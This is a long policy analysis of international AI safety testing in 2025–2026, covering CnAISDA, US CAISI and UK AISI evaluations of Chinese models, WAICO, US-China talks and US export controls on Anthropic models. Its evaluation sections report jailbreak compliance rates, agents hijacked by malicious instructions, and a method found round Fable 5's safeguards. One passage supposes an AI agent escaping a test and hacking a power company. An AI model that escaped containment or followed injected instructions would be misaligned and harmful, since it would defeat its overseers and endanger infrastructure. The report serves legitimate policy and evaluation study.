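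At the launch, CnAISDA presented a document that called for AI institutes to share good practice within a system centred on the United Nations. The document also proposed "early warning thresholds" for models that might cause a catastrophe, and a way to stop dangerous models from spreading. The last proposal is hard to reconcile with Chinese companies' habit of publishing weights, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. In an article about the launch, Fu conceded that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their openness also makes problems easier to find.

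### CnAISDA's work since the launch

CnAISDA has mostly organised meetings. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter's account of the event. It also reissued safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024 through an industry alliance linked to CAICT. The new version put slightly more emphasis on severe risks and international cooperation, but DeepSeek, which signed the first version, did not sign this one.

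At the 2026 conference, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening discussion on AI safety and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including members of the conference's British, American, Singaporean and South Korean delegations, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. It is unclear from the account whether any of them worked for an AI institute. Yao told the meeting that trust depends on open methods, shared standards and evaluations that others can reproduce, which is close to what the Network's members had agreed among themselves in February.

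CnAISDA promised to continue research on evaluations, promote standards and represent China in exchanges with foreign institutes. It still described itself as a collaborative network and a platform for dialogue, and announced no tests of its own. The government meanwhile began a separate project to develop a safety benchmark for AI models that addresses concerns such as data leaks and false answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

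### A serious counterpart or a diplomatic front

The people behind CnAISDA are the best reason to take it seriously. Yao and Zeng have warned for years that advanced AI could escape human control. Xue Lan, another leading figure, advises China's cabinet, the State Council. Singer and colleagues believe these experts are genuinely worried and have some influence. The researchers cite a Politburo study session in April 2025, which warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

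Some of its members also do work similar to that of British and American testers. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, published a framework for managing severe AI risks and tested Chinese and foreign models against it. The laboratory ran evaluations on Inspect, UK AISI's public platform. CAICT, another member, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu that month. It placed one in its "controllable" category, three in "low risk" and nine in "medium risk", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Most of CAICT's reported results did not name the models, but the Network also withheld model names in its third exercise.

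Sceptics have stronger evidence about CnAISDA itself. Without staff or a budget, it cannot do much, and its website existed only in English, which suggests that it was mainly for foreigners. Singer and colleagues concluded that the government probably backed it largely to gain a place in international discussions. Official interest in severe risks has also been uneven. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* reports that a committee of China's standards body mentioned "long-term risks", including deception by AI, in an early draft of a technical standard, but the first draft of the more authoritative national version left them out.

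CnAISDA has had little visible effect on companies. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy. A year later the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and found published safety results for only 31, or 3.6%. Nine of those had results by release day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The overall figure is very low, even though it covers releases since 2021, many of which were probably minor or weak models, and companies may have tested others privately.

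CnAISDA is therefore best understood as a diplomatic body, though "front" is too harsh a word because its members include real testers. A foreign institute that wants a meeting could reasonably approach CnAISDA, but one that wants to compare test results would do better to approach Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT. The English-language evidence is thin. Elmgren and Guest helped write four of the main accounts, so agreement among those accounts should not count as independent confirmation.

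### American and British tests of Chinese models

US CAISI can test Chinese models without an invitation. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate the most advanced ones and publish the results. In its first large study, in September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The study used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private ones that US CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

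The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. In security tests, US CAISI made clearly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

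In May 2026 US CAISI (2026) published a study of DeepSeek V4 Pro that showed how much the choice of tests matters. DeepSeek's own figures indicated that the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier, while US CAISI's indicated that it was about eight months behind.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
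| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract reasoning, partly private (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Software engineering, private (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

US CAISI calculated the delay with a method that psychologists developed for exams. It assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, choosing the values that best fit all the results. The probability that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. US CAISI then converts ability into a score and finds when the best American models had a similar score. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

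The newest Chinese models have done better. US CAISI (2026) finished testing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026 and found its overall performance similar to that of an American model about six months older, and its hacking performance similar to that of one about four months older. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, compared the release dates of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with those of closed models that performed about as well on cyber tasks, and estimated a gap of four to seven months. That gap is between open and closed models rather than between China and the United States, though both open models are Chinese.

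US CAISI's most recent published evaluation of a Chinese model appears to be a joint one with UK AISI. The two institutes tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Moonshot had released the model a week earlier and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes were therefore still publishing joint results on a new model almost two years after the tests of Claude and o1.

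They first used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives the model a known flaw in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target machine. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

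The institutes also ran "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models had done so in six and seven. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so these results do not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

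US CAISI published both July reports on individual Chinese models after White House officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing model assessments. The US government has now published more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

### Objections to the American method

The most obvious objection is that the American government reports the largest American leads on tests that few others can run. A Chinese developer cannot inspect PortBench to see whether a task is faulty or whether its model needed different settings. Keeping tests private is scientifically useful because models cannot have memorised the answers, but it also means that only US CAISI can tell whether the gap comes from DeepSeek's weakness or the agency's own mistake.

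Several facts make deliberate bias less likely. US CAISI chose its tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results, used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's published scores. ARC-AGI-2, which an outside foundation runs, also showed a large gap. The institute has reported results that favour China, too. In 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests, although in 2025 it had found DeepSeek's best model more expensive to use than a comparable American one.

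The overall estimate of an eight-month delay is more doubtful than the scores. US CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software, science, reasoning and mathematics. Another tester could reasonably give more weight to mathematics, where DeepSeek did well, and report a shorter delay.

The 2025 security comparison didn't separate the developers' nationality from the openness of their models. DeepSeek publishes its weights, while three of the four American models were closed. Safeguards on an open model are of limited value, even if they resist attempts to trick the model, because users can retrain it to remove them. Comparing DeepSeek only with gpt-oss, which is also open, would have shown more about how Chinese and American developers differ. NIST's summary also gave some results only as ratios, such as "12 times more likely", which don't show how common a fault is.

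US CAISI's propaganda test is harder to defend as neutral science, because it measures how often a model repeats the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and has no published equivalent for other governments. The test is still informative. US CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Chinese rules require developers to check that their models do not produce politically sensitive content, and a model that passes this check could fail the American test as a result. The two countries therefore could not agree on a shared standard for this kind of "safety".

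Political statements have made the results less persuasive abroad. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the 2025 study an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed "American AI dominates". Because of that language, an official in Kenya choosing a cheap model might discount a sound warning about DeepSeek's security. Such officials would trust a test by Singapore's institute more, and US CAISI could help by lending the institute the private tasks.

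### The case for admitting China

China is a leading developer, and a science of AI evaluation that excludes it will miss many important models. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, ranked China's Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026, though it had fallen to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Estimates of China's gap with the United States vary widely. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported an October estimate of 3% on one set of benchmark scores. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested the gap could grow to nine months, partly because Chinese companies were losing access to advanced chips. Even nine months behind the United States, China would be far ahead of most of the Network's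 members.

Outside testing also comes too late to prevent the release of a dangerous open model. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 22 days before US CAISI finished assessing it. In August Z.ai warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A Chinese partner could have helped foreign institutes test the model during those two weeks and send their findings to Z.ai, but they had no such partner and had to rely on the company's goodwill.

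The dangers are shared, too. A criminal in Brazil could use a Chinese model to attack a hospital in China or the United States. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reports that Chinese and foreign scientists made a similar argument about AI-assisted cyber attacks and the biological risks likely to follow, and called for better evaluations.

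Admitting China might also carry less risk than opponents fear. The Network's published tests have used public questions, public software and mostly open models, all of which Chinese scientists can already obtain. Some members already work with Chinese organisations. Singapore has collaborated with BAAI on red-teaming, and its institute co-hosted a workshop that Beijing-AISI supported, according to AI Safety Connect's *Frontier Labs AI Safety Workshop*.

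### The case against

Espionage is the most serious objection to including China. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Several Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to distillation. If the accusation is right, an evaluation network would be an attractive place to learn what American models can do and how testers get round the models' safeguards.

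Opponents also worry about military use. CnAISDA's members include a body that serves the military industry, and in March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts technology transfers to it. Contact with BAAI is still legal, but it is unclear how much technical work is allowed, so an American scientist might prefer to avoid contact. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models. One annex covers Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force, and another is classified, so the public cannot examine all the evidence. The committee wanted the United States to work with its allies on the problem.

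The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has made a related proposal, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认"双线失守"* (2026), a Chinese translation and commentary. The Commerce Department would assess the security risks of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of release and coordinate a response with allies. In such a network, China would be the subject of the tests. The deadline is probably too short for good work, since even the preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 took a week.

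Sharing tests could also help China build stronger models. Developers can train on test tasks, and a method that reveals a hidden ability may show them how to improve it. The risk is greatest for the private tests that the Network does not normally share. Even so, officials speak more freely in a small group of allies, and British and American testers might share less at meetings that included China, even when the agenda was harmless. The other members would then learn less.

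Finally, a Chinese member might not be free to report unfavorable findings about a Chinese model, because the state supervises all of CnAISDA's institutions. US CAISI has a similar problem because it openly promotes American interests in the Network, but American companies and journalists can contradict it in public.

### What rivals could safely do together

The disagreement is partly about which work China would join. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* lists four dangers of cooperation: it might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other technologies, or give the rival a chance to do deliberate harm. These dangers vary considerably with the kind of work.

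| Kind of work | Main danger | How members could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used | An inspector learns about a data centre's equipment and security, or a partner hides a flaw that lets it cheat | Check only agreed facts, and develop the method in public with rewards for finding flaws |
| Protocols: shared definitions, procedures and good practice | A government steers the standard to favour its own companies | Limit the work to established knowledge |
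| Infrastructure: shared software or computing power | A partner tampers with it or uses it for something harmful | Share testing platforms such as Inspect, but not computing power |
| Evaluations: joint tests of models | The test exposes secrets about weapons or national defences | Use public tasks and exclude weapons |

The paper favours the first two kinds of work but does not rule out the others, and it draws on Cold War precedents. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because both countries were safer if neither fired one by accident. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing the design of the weapons. A method for stopping an AI agent from ignoring a shutdown command might be a modern equivalent, if it did not also make the agent more capable.

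By these standards, the Network's guidance for evaluators is a good starting point. It is already public, it sets out established methods, and Chinese testers could say where it doesn't suit their models. They could also repeat the Mandarin tests that Australia ran in a 2025 joint exercise. Neither activity requires full membership or access to unreleased models. Private hacking tasks and anything about weapons should not be shared with them, just as they are already withheld from most of the Network's members.

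This limited arrangement is sensible, but neither side has an obvious incentive to propose it. US CAISI would find a Chinese guest hard to justify at home, given its stated aims in the Network. China might not accept a junior role in a group that left it out, especially now that it wants to build an alternative structure for governing AI. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) noted this ambition in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. China has since founded its own organisation in Shanghai and agreed to talks with Washington, both of which let it discuss AI risks without the Network.

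## China's other routes: the World AI Cooperation Organization and talks with Washington

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), China's new organisation in Shanghai, aims to spread AI technology, mainly among developing countries. In July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. China's bilateral talks with the United States, which the two governments announced that September, serve a different purpose. Neither the organisation nor the talks appear to include joint tests of AI models, the Network's original speciality.

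### From proposal to organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a paper written shortly before the signing, he presented the proposal with a thirteen-point plan for governing AI. The plan, reproduced in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". According to Mo (2026) in *Agreement on global AI organization signed*, the Chinese foreign ministry said WAICO would help close the gap between countries that benefit from AI and those that do not.

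Little happened in public for most of the following year. President Xi Jinping repeated the proposal at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that autumn, and China and Zambia formed a group at the United Nations to help countries develop their AI skills, according to the newsletter article *China Plants The Flag* (aicentral, 2026). In June 2026 Chinese officials said they were speeding up preparations (CGTN, 2026). But no country had announced before the signing that it would join, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Chinese diplomats had presumably persuaded most of the signatories in private.

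The countries signed on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened. Eight more signed at the end of the month, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), a notice reposted by Fudan University. Klerk.ru (2026), a Russian business site, later put the total at 38, one more than the two groups combined.

Russia still had to approve the agreement after signing it. Its prime minister did so by decree in November and told the foreign ministry to notify China, Vesti (2026) reported. Klerk.ru says both the decree and the agreement took effect on 26 November. That date may apply only to the decree, since a treaty of this kind usually takes effect once a certain number of countries have accepted it.

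### What WAICO is for

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), a summary of the agreement by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its role is to promote cooperation and ensure that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The summary says that WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai but does not describe its governing bodies, budget or voting rules.

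In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet countries, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. Klerk.ru adds that members will exchange experience and technology, coordinate their national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and bring AI into industry and medicine.

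Neither list mentions safety testing, though "safe" appears among WAICO's aims and testing could enter its work later through technical standards. A standard for medical chatbots, for example, might require developers to measure how often their product gives dangerous advice. WAICO would not need secret information to set such a standard, and its known functions do not require members to exchange any.

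At the conference Xi urged countries to embrace open-source AI and criticised the overuse of national security as a justification, according to aicentral. He was probably referring to American restrictions on technology, and the criticism is partly fair, because officials can cite security to protect commercial interests. As for open-source AI, Chinese developers often publish a model's weights but seldom its safety results, so a WAICO member that downloads a Chinese model may know very little about its dangers.

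### Who joined

China's foreign ministry named the representatives of only five other countries in its summary. RIA Novosti (2026), a Russian state news agency, named all 29 signatories. The table combines the agency's list with the eight countries in the Fudan notice.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
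| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

No Five Eyes country is on either list, and Kenya is the only Network member that is. India is also missing, although every other member of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that China helped to found, has signed. Singapore stayed out while seven of its Southeast Asian neighbours joined. It already works with Chinese testers and may not think it needs another organisation for that.

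Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reported that 102 countries and international organisations sent representatives to the conference. Some of those countries are probably waiting to see what WAICO does.

### Kenya's two memberships

Kenya probably signed. RIA Novosti and aicentral both name it, and RIA's list has ten African countries if Kenya is included, which matches the number in a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times. However, RIA's account isn't wholly reliable, because it differs from the Chinese foreign ministry's on who signed for Russia. KBC (2026), the site of Kenya's public broadcaster, oddly did not mention Kenya in its story about the founding of WAICO. This is only weak evidence against Kenya having signed, because the story named just the five countries that the Chinese ministry named.

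Belonging to both groups should cause Kenya few problems for now. Almost all of the Network's material is public, so Kenya could share what it has learned with WAICO without revealing secrets. Tanzania, another signatory, also uses Kiswahili and could benefit from the Kiswahili prompts that Kenya helped check in the Network's second exercise.

Trouble is more likely if the Network starts to exchange sensitive material, such as the jailbreaking methods in the Canadian proposal. An American official might object to sending these to a government that also belongs to WAICO, which is based in Shanghai. Excluding Kenya for that reason would be unfair unless WAICO obliged its members to share such material, and nothing in the published descriptions suggests that it does. The Network could address the concern more directly by asking every member to promise in writing not to pass on specified files.

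### A Chinese safety benchmark

Three days before the signing, a research centre under China's industry ministry asked companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark for generative AI. The centre thought existing frameworks were inadequate and wanted a standard testing platform that would help companies comply with the rules. Chen reported that it would cover 31 risks and assess models on six qualities:

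- content safety;
- value alignment, or whether a model behaves in line with chosen values;
- robustness;
- fairness;
- privacy protection;
- trustworthiness.

The testers plan to combine human oversight with automated stress tests and fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs to see whether it fails. They also want to curb jailbreaking.

Some of this overlaps with the Network's work, which has also covered privacy and jailbreaking. None of the six qualities is specifically about weapons or hacking, though the 31 risks may include them. The project is therefore closer to a general product test than to the national security tests that US CAISI runs.

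Chen's report does not mention China inviting other countries to help design or use the benchmark. Applications were apparently due the day after the notice appeared, which would have left foreign institutes almost no time to apply. China could still offer the finished benchmark to other WAICO members, since the organisation aims to harmonise technical standards. Many of the tests could be useful to them, but the "content safety" tests would need the most care because they probably cover political speech. A Brazilian regulator would have no reason to penalise a model for describing a Chinese protest accurately. If China published each group of tests separately, other countries could adopt the privacy tests and leave out the political ones.

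### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after President Trump's summit with Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The United States said both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence". Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term, and its own statement the next day referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*).

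The two governments probably disagree more about the name than about the subject, because the Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general. The difference could matter if the dialogue covered only what researchers normally mean by the term, which is AI that far surpasses human abilities. Officials might then not discuss the hacking tools that criminals can already use.

They also took opposite positions at the United Nations that month. CNews (2026) reported that an American representative told the Security Council the United States opposed global governance of AI and handing responsibility to international organisations, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation. The American position is consistent with direct talks, in which neither side has to accept rules written by other countries.

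The two sides were due to hold their next exchange by November, when Trump attended the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. APEC's 21 members adopted a text on AI there. According to the Russian newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026), it set common rules and made raising living standards the priority. "Rules" is probably too strong, because APEC's commitments do not normally bind its members. It is unclear whether American and Chinese officials held their own exchange on AI in Shenzhen, or whether either government has used the incident channel.

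The channel could be valuable even without any exchange of test results. Suppose an American developer's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Chinese investigators trace the attack to servers in the United States and suspect the American military. The United States could use the channel to tell them quickly that the attack was an accident, identify the servers and say whether the developer had shut them down. This would reveal that American safeguards had failed, but the United States would gain little from secrecy because the victim would already have found the attack.

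A message of this kind is most useful if the two governments decide in advance what counts as an incident and who will answer. A telephone line alone is not enough. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel could fail in the same way, especially if one government thought the other had caused the incident deliberately.

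### What each arrangement could share

WAICO, the incident channel and the Network could each carry different information about AI. Much of this comparison is inference, because WAICO and the channel are new.

| | WAICO | US–China channel and dialogue | The Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 38 signatories, according to Klerk.ru | Two governments | Ten members |
| Suitable material | Training, open-source software and technical standards | Warnings of incidents and explanations of what happened | Test methods, software and results for open models |
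| Material it is unlikely to carry | Secret threat descriptions or private test items | Test items, attack tools or complete test records | Classified information or access to unreleased models |
| Main weakness for AI testing | No testing role in the published lists of functions | Officials may stop talking during a political dispute | No announced system for sending sensitive material |

The three could complement one another if, for example, Z.ai released an open-weight model that was unusually good at attacking hospital networks. The Network's members could compare their tests of the model, and WAICO could train hospital staff in Mozambique to protect their systems. Washington could use the incident channel to warn Beijing that criminals were using the model, and ask it to contact Z.ai.

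Even together, the three arrangements would not let American and Chinese testers read each other's code and test records the way the teams did in the Network's first exercise. The two governments could use their dialogue to arrange a similar exchange on public mathematics questions, which would reveal almost nothing sensitive. Even a project this small would help each side judge how far to trust the other's measurements.

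### Wider access or rival blocs

Supporters of WAICO see it as a way for poorer countries to gain technology and influence. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC. The argument is strong because a developing country that joined the Network would get useful advice on measuring a model, but might first need computers, training and a model in its own language.

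Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and AI cooperation centres with several regional groups, according to China Economic Review. He also promised to introduce a Chinese weather-warning system in 30 countries. If more than 130 developing countries shared the training places equally, each would get fewer than eight a year. This is modest, though eight trained engineers could make a difference to a small ministry. The promises came from China rather than WAICO, and the cooperation centres would serve regional groups that include many non-members. WAICO has yet to show that its members get access they could not get otherwise.

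The opposing view is that WAICO divides AI governance between a Western group and a Chinese one. The June paper on WAICO compared 15 agreements and institutions and concluded that AI governance was acquiring a "second center of gravity". According to aicentral's summary, none of the eight Western or like-minded bodies in the study put development at the centre of its work. This finding supports both views, because WAICO fills a gap that the Western bodies left but is separate from them.

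A United Nations vote in November showed a similar division. One of the General Assembly's committees approved a Russian resolution that called for wider access to AI and opposed letting a few companies or countries monopolise it. CNews reported 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 42 abstentions, with Western countries objecting particularly to the passages on sharing technology. But the resolution was not about WAICO, and the many abstentions suggest that many governments did not want to choose a side.

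WAICO's members do not form a unified bloc either. Serbia and Georgia are candidates to join the European Union, and Kenya works with the American and British institutes. The Network left China out before China proposed WAICO, so it is unfair to blame WAICO alone for the division.

The organisation could still deepen the split if its standards conflicted with those of other countries. A developer might then have to test the same model twice, and a small government might not know which result to believe. WAICO could avoid some of this by using the Network's publicly available guidance as a starting point for any testing standard. Kenya would be the obvious country to suggest this.

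## The American restrictions of 2026 on foreign access to AI models

Chinese testers have never had privileged access to unreleased American models, while British testers have had it since 2023, but only as a favour. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreigners from using two new models without a licence. It exempted some foreign employees of approved organisations after two weeks and lifted the controls after 18 days. In September Anthropic withheld another model from UK AISI, and the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them, a request it reportedly dropped in October.

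### The export controls of June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June. Fable is the public version, with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos has fewer safeguards and is meant for approved organisations that defend computer systems. UK AISI tested both before release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of attempts by the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff to break Fable's safeguards. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

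At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown published on Mondaq. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

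The letter did not exempt allies, so UK AISI, as a foreign body, presumably needed a licence to continue its tests. Britain's membership of Five Eyes made no difference. The AUKUS exemption did not help because it applies to the State Department's arms controls, not the Commerce Department's rules.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards, according to a later Anthropic statement summarised by MLex (2026). Anthropic thought the reaction excessive. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws the model found were minor, already known and ones that other public models could also find. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

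UK AISI may have found more serious problems. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one peer said the institute had found ways round the safeguards before launch, including some that could produce instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister confirmed only that UK AISI had tested the models. The peer's claim does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's, because a way round the safeguards can be dangerous on one subject without being universal.

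The government relaxed the controls in stages. Tech Policy Press reported that on 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. A British engineer at an approved American power company could therefore use Mythos 5 while a British government tester apparently could not.

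*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after a review. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, but the government had cleared Mythos 5 only for American organisations. Foreign access therefore remained incomplete after the legal controls ended, and Anthropic promised to work with the government on adding foreign partners. On 8 July Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, said that the United States had delayed British access to advanced models "in recent weeks", and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not dispute this (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

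### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal grounds in his letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A Commerce Department regulation also lets officials require a licence for exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The department often sends companies private letters of this kind, usually to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

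The regulation on military intelligence was a poor basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Britons. It is also doubtful whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that letting a foreigner in the United States use a controlled technology counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology to that person. A Fable user types a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought the department lacked this power.

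The department could reply that access gives away the technology indirectly, because a rival can train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the rule on releases to foreigners in the United States excludes "object code", the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. Unless a court or Congress settles the question, the department could send a similar letter to any developer without warning.

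A published rule would be better for allies. Mondaq suggests that the department could specify the technical features that worry it and control every model that has them. The rule could also exempt named countries or institutes, and companies would have time to prepare.

### Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations only. It was the first time the company had left UK AISI out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on a Financial Times report. Anthropic did not explain the decision, but said it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access "as quickly as possible".

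British national security officials feared that Anthropic's decision to deny Britain access to its new model was the start of a trend. Some suspected, without confirmation, that Washington had requested it, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the Financial Times report. The Financial Times had reported in August that the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to advanced models.

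According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Byrne that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. This was partly reassuring, since it meant Anthropic had not singled Britain out, but UK AISI had previously been treated better than other foreign organisations. Ticong pointed out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that UK AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected American organisations.

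OpenAI did not follow Anthropic's example. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release the same week.

### The White House request and its reversal

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Its director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who had reportedly told US CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day, in a story carried by Business Standard.

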